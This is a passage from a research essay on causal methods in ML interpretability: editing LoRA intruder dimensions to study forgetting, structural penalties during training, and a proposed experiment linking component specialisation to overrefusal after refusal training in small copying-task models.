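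Forgetting never fell by much more than half, even when λ was as low as 0.1. Some of the remaining forgetting may come from weaker intruders, since the edit changed only one per matrix, and some may be unrelated to them.

Restoring the leading directions of other fine-tuned models has had similarly mixed effects on accuracy. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), replacing the dominant singular vectors with the pretrained ones consistently reduced forgetting across several LoRA-like methods. After LoRA, the replacement largely preserved a Qwen model's accuracy but lowered a Llama model's by about 27 percentage points.

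### The control on neighbouring vectors

An edit can reduce forgetting for reasons unrelated to its target. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the RoBERTa models, this time scaling down, for each intruder, an original singular vector with a similar singular value. Forgetting increased sharply, and accuracy dropped more than when they scaled down the intruders.

This shows that the models don't benefit from weakening just any strong direction. But the neighbours belong to the pretrained model, so damaging them should be harmful, whereas the intruders come from the update. Weakening an intruder moves the matrix back towards its original values, and any edit that does this might reduce forgetting. At the extreme, removing the whole update removes all of the forgetting. A better comparison would shrink the update by the same amount without targeting the intruders.

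Such a comparison probably matters, because scaling down an entire LoRA update, without regard to singular vectors, can have a similar effect to scaling down only the intruders. In *MemSFT* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA on biology instructions scored 32.1 on its new task and averaged 73.6 on five other tests. Multiplying its entire update by 0.8 reduced the new-task score to 31.2 and raised the average to 78.0. Most of the recovery came from one test, which went from 44.0 to 63.8.

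In theory, the size of the update can also cause forgetting directly. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear classifier whose new training examples are perpendicular to its old ones. The paper defines forgetting as a fall in the normalised margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds its nearest rival's, divided by the overall size of the weights. In its strictest case, an update q times the size of the original weights multiplies the old margin by 1/√(1 + q²), so with q = 0.75 the margin falls to 80% of its original value. The scores on old examples don't change in this model, only their size relative to the weights, so it explains a loss of robustness better than it explains wrong answers.

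Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, found a more abrupt effect in a simplified model of attention. The model's internal representations stay close to the pretrained ones until the size of the update passes a threshold, then move away. A high learning rate or a long training run could therefore cause both intruders and forgetting by enlarging the update.

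### Predicting where intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tried to separate these explanations. They first worked out how strong an update must be to create an intruder in a given matrix. Let s multiply the trained update, so that s = 1 is the model as trained. An intruder should appear when s exceeds

s* = θ / (strongest singular value of the scaled update)

where θ depends only on the original matrix. If θ is 3 and the strongest singular value is 2, then s* = 1.5, and the update would have to be 50% stronger to create an intruder. For a square matrix, θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the original singular values σᵢ, and z lies just above the largest of them. Many singular values crowded near the top make φ large and the threshold low. The derivation assumes that the update's directions bear no special relation to the original ones.

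Before running any tests, Xie and Alanwar set two criteria for success. The predicted threshold had to be within a factor of two of the measured one for at least 70% of weight matrices, which they call layers, and the rank correlation between the predicted and measured thresholds had to be at least 0.6. They recorded these criteria in their analysis code but not in an outside registry. They then scanned 18 LoRA adapters (trained updates) for seven base models, trying 25 values of s for each matrix, for a total of 9,840 layer scans.

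The predictions were within a factor of two for 82.2% of layers, and the average rank correlation was 0.661. Its 95% interval, 0.583 to 0.736, extends slightly below the threshold. Xie and Alanwar computed the interval by resampling whole adapters, because layers are not independent. They also predicted that at least 30% of layers would satisfy a classical condition limiting how far singular vectors can rotate, but none did.

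The first success is less impressive than it sounds. Giving every layer the median threshold of its own adapter would have been within a factor of two 83% of the time, though finding that median requires the scans. A simpler rule, which uses the largest original singular value in place of θ, was right for 71% of layers and had a slightly higher rank correlation, 0.72. Better evidence for the theory is that it separated layers with intruders from layers without them in the adapters as trained. When Xie and Alanwar compared one layer of each kind, the theory ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

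They then measured how strong each of 16 adapters had to be before the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose to 1.5 times its original value. This strength had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median intruder threshold. But both are expressed as multiples of the adapter's own strength, so doubling every value in an update would halve both. Some of the correlation would therefore exist even if intruders were harmless.

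In a second batch of 59 planned tests, Xie and Alanwar pooled adapters trained with different ranks and learning rates. They observe that predicted and measured thresholds had a higher rank correlation for a pooled sweep than for the adapters in it, because the sweep covered about a tenfold range of thresholds. A wider range of settings can make the same rule look more accurate, even without a common cause.

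### Equal amounts of change in different places

The norm-matched tests control for the size of the update. For a given adapter, Xie and Alanwar made two versions, one with the update scaled only in layers predicted to be above their thresholds and the other with it scaled only in layers predicted to be below. They gave both versions the same total Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If forgetting depended only on this norm, both versions should cause the same amount of forgetting.

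On a rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B, with the update at twice its trained strength, changing the layers above threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. Changing the other layers raised it to 39, which gives the paper's headline ratio of 240. On Qwen, at four times the trained strength, the increases were 4.20 and 2.69, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio on Llama was about 1.5.

The Mistral figure needs careful reading for three reasons. First, perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, so it exaggerates differences between badly damaged models. The loss increases were about 7.6 and 2.1, a ratio of 3.6. Second, the two groups were very unequal in size. Each Mistral adapter changes 224 matrices, and 221 of them were above threshold, which presumably left only three in the other group. A model with three heavily altered matrices may do better than one with 221 for reasons unrelated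 to intruders. Qwen's split of 143 to 53 is a fairer comparison, and the difference there is modest. Third, doubling or quadrupling an update tests a more damaged model than anyone would deploy.

Xie and Alanwar regard the ratios as lower bounds, because matching the norms pushed some of the lower group past their thresholds. That is plausible and would explain why the ratios on Qwen and Llama are small. But updates with equal norms can have different effects, because a direction in an update changes the model's output only when inputs have a component along it. Suppose two updates each have a single direction of strength 5, so their norms are equal. If the average squared input along that direction is 1 for the first update and 0.04 for the second, their average squared effects on the output are 25 and 1.

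Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can matter in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*. They edited 18 finished adapters to make the strengths of each update's directions more even while keeping their sum fixed. The average score rose from 68.0 to 72.1 on the trained tasks and from 69.6 to 72.8 on other abilities. These gains could suggest that uneven strengths had caused the forgetting.

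However, evening out the strengths also makes the update smaller. Strengths of 9 and 1 have squares that add up to 82, whereas 5 and 5 give 50. The average squared effect on the layers' outputs fell to about a tenth of its original value. Tian and colleagues therefore tried multiplying each matrix's update by a single number, which leaves the unevenness as it was:

| Edit | Compared with the evened-out adapters: trained task | Compared with the evened-out adapters: other abilities |
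|---|---|---|
| One multiplier, same Frobenius norm | 1.44 points worse | 1.23 points worse |
| One multiplier, same average effect on outputs | 0.62 points better | 0.32 points worse |

Neither difference in the second row is statistically significant. With only the first control, the structure would have seemed to matter, but the second control reproduced most of the benefit by weakening the update. Xie and Alanwar's tests matched the Frobenius norm, so we can't tell from them whether the layers above the threshold did more damage because they had intruders or because their updates changed the model's activations more.

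### Simpler ways to get the same benefit

Xie and Alanwar also used their theory to derive a training rule, which caps α separately in each layer so that the strongest direction of the update stays below the threshold. On the rank-256 Mistral adapter, where 91% of layers had intruders, the rule cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without hurting performance on the new task.

They then ran two controls that make this result harder to interpret. The first used the same α in every layer, with the same average strength as the rule, and worked about as well. The layer-by-layer rule had 16% better perplexity, but no corresponding gain in accuracy. The second kept the original α and halved the learning rate. It did better still, cutting the rise in perplexity to 1.12 with similar results on the new task. These figures come from single training runs, so the order of the two best methods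 could change with another seed.

Halving the learning rate also reduced the share of layers with intruders from 91% to 27%, so the learning rate changes both quantities, as a common cause would. The result therefore doesn't show that intruders are irrelevant. Xie and Alanwar think their theory indicates how much to shrink an update and that the method matters less. On Qwen, whose adapter already had few intruders, halving the learning rate made little difference, as they had predicted. That supports using the threshold as a warning sign, but the uniform control gives little reason to think that treating each layer differently matters.

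### What an edit can establish

The λ experiment supports the causal claim that, in these fine-tuned models, reducing the strongest intruders reduces forgetting. The learning rate cannot explain this effect because it is the same before and after the edit. This would be useful to someone who wanted to repair a finished model with many intruders, whatever had produced them.

Preventing intruders during training might not have prevented the forgetting, because every weight can adjust to a constraint imposed during training, whereas an edit leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The optimiser might reach another solution to the new task that disturbs old abilities just as much.

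Fully fine-tuned models show that forgetting can happen in another way. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its update over about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, and the strongest direction typically reached less than 1% of the intruder threshold. Fully fine-tuned models still forget, and in most of Shuttleworth and colleagues' comparisons they forget more than LoRA models.

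In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) found an edit that works in the opposite way. They fully fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each, decomposed the updates, and removed the many weak directions while keeping the few strong ones. This recovered 80.9% of the performance lost on the tests that fine-tuning had damaged, and kept 73.1% of the improvement on other tests. Blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones recovered 76.3% of the loss but kept only 55.8% of the improvement. The same side effect can therefore depend on strong directions after one kind of training and on weak ones after another.

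So for the overrefusal study, editing a model after refusal training could identify which parts carry the unwanted refusals, much as patching identified the parts that carry the refusal token. But Bruijns and colleagues' hypothesis concerns how a model's organisation before refusal training affects what that training does. To test it, a researcher has to change the organisation before fine-tuning.

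## Changing the structure during training

To change a model's organisation before fine-tuning, a researcher can add a term to the pretraining loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = task loss + λ × S

S is the structural measure. A positive λ penalizes structure, so training reduces it, and a negative λ rewards it. The researcher then fine-tunes all the models in the same way and checks whether the side effect varies with the structure. Because the researcher sets λ, a lucky seed or a high learning rate can't explain why one group of models has more structure than another.

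S has to change smoothly with the weights because training follows gradients. Accuracy after ablation can't serve as S, since it stays constant until an answer flips.

Unlike an edit to a finished model, a penalty during training shows whether a model has to learn the structure in the first place.

### Class selectivity in image networks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, used this method on image classifiers. Many units in these networks respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the others, and researchers often use these units to explain how a network works. Ablation studies gave conflicting results about whether the selective units helped, partly because several units can serve the same function.

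For each unit, Leavitt and Morcos computed a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A hypothetical unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for all other classes has an index of 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

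They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. Then they subtracted α times this average from the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained networks with 20 random seeds for each value of α.

Before reporting results, they set out what each outcome would mean. Earlier studies had found that more selective networks sometimes generalised worse. If selectivity caused the worse generalisation, reducing it should raise accuracy. If networks need selectivity, accuracy should fall, and if selectivity is a by-product, accuracy should stay the same.

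The effect of reducing selectivity on accuracy depended on the network. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, α = −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was back to its original level. As α dropped below −3.5, accuracy fell further below that level. In ResNet20, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

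Encouraging selectivity was harmful everywhere. Even the smallest positive α significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5.

Someone who tried only α = −3 on ResNet18 would have seen no difference and could have concluded that selectivity was irrelevant, although a weaker penalty improved the network.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had satisfied the penalty by spreading selective responses over several units, none of which looks selective alone. They searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, but it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the penalty was less effective there.

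### Syntactic attention in language models

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT-type models, which learn by filling in masked words. Some of their attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this structure by checking how often the best head for each relation attended most to the grammatically correct word.

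The researchers first looked for a correlation across 25 copies of BERT that others had pretrained with different seeds. The structure did not correlate with the models' loss or with their scores on a grammar test that used pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues report R² values of −2821 for loss and −317 for grammar, but a line fitted to the same points can't have a negative R². The values probably come from treating the structural score itself as a prediction of the other quantity, and so mostly reflect a difference in scale. With 25 runs, the chance of detecting a correlation reaches 80% only if its true strength is about 0.53 or more, so Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate one.

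For the training experiment, they summed the strongest attention for each pair of grammatically linked words, multiplied the sum by λ and added it to the loss. They trained each version with three seeds. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE score | Grammar score |
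|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure damaged the models' grammar. Promoting it did not improve grammar and made everything else worse. After 300,000 steps, the gap in grammar had widened, with suppressed models scoring 0.62 and ordinary models 0.75, and the small advantage of brief suppression had disappeared.

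A threshold could explain why syntactic attention mattered even though it did not correlate with performance on grammar. Models with promoted syntactic attention started to do well on grammar before it had finished developing, so Chen and colleagues suggested that it only needs to reach a certain level. If all 25 copies of BERT were above that level, differences in their syntactic attention would not affect their grammar, but a penalty that pushed a model below it would affect that model's grammar.

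Class selectivity shows the opposite problem. It develops reliably in networks that classify images well, but the networks did as well or better with much less of it. A researcher who saw only the correlation could easily conclude that selectivity caused the good performance. So a strong correlation between specialisation and overrefusal would not show that specialisation protects a model, and a weak correlation among models of the same setting would not rule this out.

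Timing mattered too. Chen and colleagues found that if they penalized syntactic attention for too long, it never developed properly after they removed the penalty. Removing the penalty around step 6,000, while the model was rapidly learning an alternative strategy, produced the worst models. They also cite follow-up work which found that networks need class selectivity only briefly, early in training.

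### Forcing tasks into chosen components

A researcher can choose which part of a model learns what, rather than reward a measure of structure. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that masks gradients according to the training example, so that some examples update only a chosen part of the network.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a variant to confine knowledge of biology to a small part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved some attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer for this purpose. Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole model but updated only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. Text with uncertain labels updated the whole model. After training, they deleted the reserved part.

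They then fine-tuned the model on biology to see how quickly it recovered. It needed 92 million tokens to get back to the original level, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training by a standard unlearning method. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, or 92 million if the researchers had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Deleting the reserved part was therefore about as effective as never teaching the model biology. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

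This shows that researchers can control where a model stores knowledge, and that their choice affects later fine-tuning. But the benefit came from deleting part of the model. Refusal training leaves both tasks' circuits in place, and the question there is whether changes to one spread to the other.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) comes a little closer. It moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. The researchers fine-tuned the full model in the ordinary way and then deleted those experts. Of the usable methods, this one gave the lowest score on a test of hazardous knowledge, and the model's general abilities still benefited from the fine-tuning. The separation therefore seems to have survived training that was not designed to preserve it.

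In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They found that fine-tuning on one task could reduce performance on another when the two relied on many of the same components.

That fits the idea that interference travels through shared components, and the evidence comes from much larger models than those in the copying study. However, Li and colleagues identified the important components in models that they had already fine-tuned, so fine-tuning may have created some of the overlap. The result is also only an association. A direct test would freeze the shared components during fine-tuning and check whether this reduces the damage more than freezing the same number of components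 chosen at random.

In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested separating tasks from the start of training. Their small recurrent networks learned task A, then task B, then task A again. One design had a single pool of 50 units, and the other had two pools of 25, one for each task, with a shared output layer. They also scaled the initial weights by factors between 0.001 and 2.

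With large initial weights, the two designs performed alike. Separate pools reduced interference only when the initial weights were small and the tasks were dissimilar. Korte and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the difference to any one aspect of learning, because the size of the initial weights affects several at once. In a refusal experiment, separation might likewise help at some hyperparameter values and not at others. The sweep by Bruijns and colleagues did not vary the size of the initial weights.

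Penalties that encourage modular networks have a longer history. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes training methods that make simple networks easier to divide into groups of neurons, with little loss of accuracy. However, modules can look separate without being independent. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons competed during training and became specialised. After sparse training each group could work alone, but after dense training the groups relied on each other.

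A penalty can also change one structural measure without changing a related one. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that adding a small loss term concentrated the circuits found by activation patching but did not make individual neurons more specific to one class.

### An experiment for overrefusal

None of these studies measured overrefusal, but the copying tasks would make a direct test practical. The experiment would increase specialisation in some balanced models and reduce it in others, without changing the curriculum, and then train all of them to refuse one task.

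It first needs a smooth version of total specialisation. For each component c, let d_first(c) be the fall in the average probability of the right copy-first answer when mean ablation removes c, and let d_last(c) be the same for copy-last. Then

S = Σ over components c of |d_first(c) − d_last(c)|

loss = task loss − α × S

A positive α raises specialisation and a negative α lowers it. The formula uses falls in probability because a model could otherwise earn the reward by never learning one of the tasks. Computing S in full would take four extra passes through a two-layer model at every training step. Ablating one randomly chosen component per step would take less compute, but would still roughly double the total needed for training.

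The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a learning rate at which most balanced seeds learn both rules. At the study's main settings only 22 of 100 did.
2. Pretrain groups of balanced models with several positive and negative values of α, and one group with α = 0.
3. Set α to zero for the last part of pretraining, then measure specialisation with the original accuracy-based score to confirm that the groups differ.
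4. Fine-tune each model twice with the study's recipe, once to refuse copy-first and once to refuse copy-last, with no added term.
5. Record peak overrefusal, and also overrefusal at the point where the model refuses 90% of the intended task.

Balanced models that learn the rules at the main settings already route both tasks through the same attention block, so there may be little specialisation left to remove. The experiment should therefore also include imbalanced models, trained with and without a negative α. If specialisation protects these models, a negative α should reduce that protection.

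The table shows what each causal reading predicts for overrefusal, compared with models trained on the same curriculum with no added term. The last column shows a control group whose added term targets an unrelated property.

| Causal reading | Balanced, specialisation raised | Imbalanced, specialisation lowered | Balanced, unrelated term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation accounts for the curriculum's whole effect | Falls to the imbalanced level | Rises to the balanced level | No change |
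| Specialisation accounts for part of the effect | Falls part of the way | Rises part of the way | No change |
| Specialisation is a by-product of the curriculum or hyperparameters | No change | No change | No change |
| Specialisation is necessary but not sufficient | No change | Rises | No change |
| Any added term makes refusal more selective | Falls | Falls, if there is room | Falls by a similar amount |

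The first two rows assume that the added term moves specialisation all the way to the other curriculum's level. If it moves it only halfway, even a complete explanation would predict only part of the change. Plotting overrefusal against the specialisation each group reached would show this.

The experiment can also estimate how much specialisation affects overrefusal. Suppose a positive α raises average specialisation by 0.8 and lowers average overrefusal by 25 percentage points (invented numbers). Dividing −25 by 0.8 gives a change of about −31 percentage points per unit of specialisation. This calculation uses α as an instrumental variable and assumes that α affects overrefusal only through specialisation. The assumption is easier to defend for α than for the curriculum, because the researcher can design the added term to be narrow and compare it with other terms.

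The experiment would need relatively few runs. If peak overrefusal has a standard deviation of 20 points among seeds, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups, each group needs 2 × (2.80 × 20 / 15)² ≈ 28 runs. The 20-point and 15-point figures are assumptions. With one positive and one negative α, there are six groups and 168 runs. At 20 minutes for an ordinary run and 40 for a run with an added term, pretraining would take about four days on one consumer graphics card. Each extra value of α would add about 19 hours. Every run counts as an independent observation because the runs in a group differ only in their seed and the researcher assigned the groups being compared.

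### When the added term changes more than its target

The main objection to any such experiment is that the term may affect the behaviour by altering something other than the structure. Chen and colleagues respond by making the intervention as targeted as possible and accepting that the true cause may be a pattern closely associated with syntactic attention. They also point out that grammatical ability consistently appeared after the structure did, even when they changed the time at which the structure formed.

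Their penalty on attention between grammatically linked words also discourages attention to nearby words, because linked words are often close together. The suppressed models did attend less to each word's nearest neighbours. Penalising attention between equally close words with no grammatical link would help to separate the two effects.

A refusal experiment can include a similar control, in which the researcher sorts the training sequences by an arbitrary feature, such as whether the middle symbol of the query string belongs to the first or second half of the alphabet, and rewards specialisation for this division with the same formula. The control models' loss term has the same form and takes the same amount of compute. It rewards them for dividing their work between components, but not for separating copy-first from copy-last. If their overrefusal falls as much as that of the models with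 task specialisation, the separation of the two tasks is not the reason.

The control is fair only if the two terms have equal strength, and using the same α does not guarantee this. A term that the network can satisfy easily will soon have small gradients and barely affect training. The researcher could adjust α during training so that each term contributes the same share of the total gradient, and check that both groups finish with a similar task loss. Neither method is perfect, so it would also be sensible to test the control at several strengths.

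The added term could also make models slower to learn anything new, including refusal. Their peak overrefusal would then be low simply because they learn slowly, so step 5 compares models at equal levels of intended refusal. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparable control, a model with the same added parameters but no routing, to separate the effect of routing from that of the extra capacity.

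A network may also satisfy the loss term without changing as the researcher intended. With a negative α, it could develop redundant blocks that make S look low. With a positive α, it could use one block only to signal which rule applies and still send both answers through a shared route. To catch such cases, the researcher should test the trained models with techniques not used in the loss term, such as ablating pairs of blocks or patching individual inputs, much as Leavitt and Morcos searched for hidden selectivity.

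Changing the structure by a different method would be a stronger check. Gradient routing could let copy-last sequences update the second layer's feed-forward block but not its attention block, and let copy-first sequences update the attention block but not the feed-forward block. Gradient routing would probably have different side effects from the loss term, so similar changes in overrefusal under both methods would be hard to explain without specialisation.

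Finally, the added term might change how many balanced models learn the two rules, in which case filtering runs by accuracy would bias the comparison. The main analysis should therefore include every run and report the share of successful runs in each group. If those shares differ substantially, part of any change in overrefusal may come from how well the models learned the tasks.
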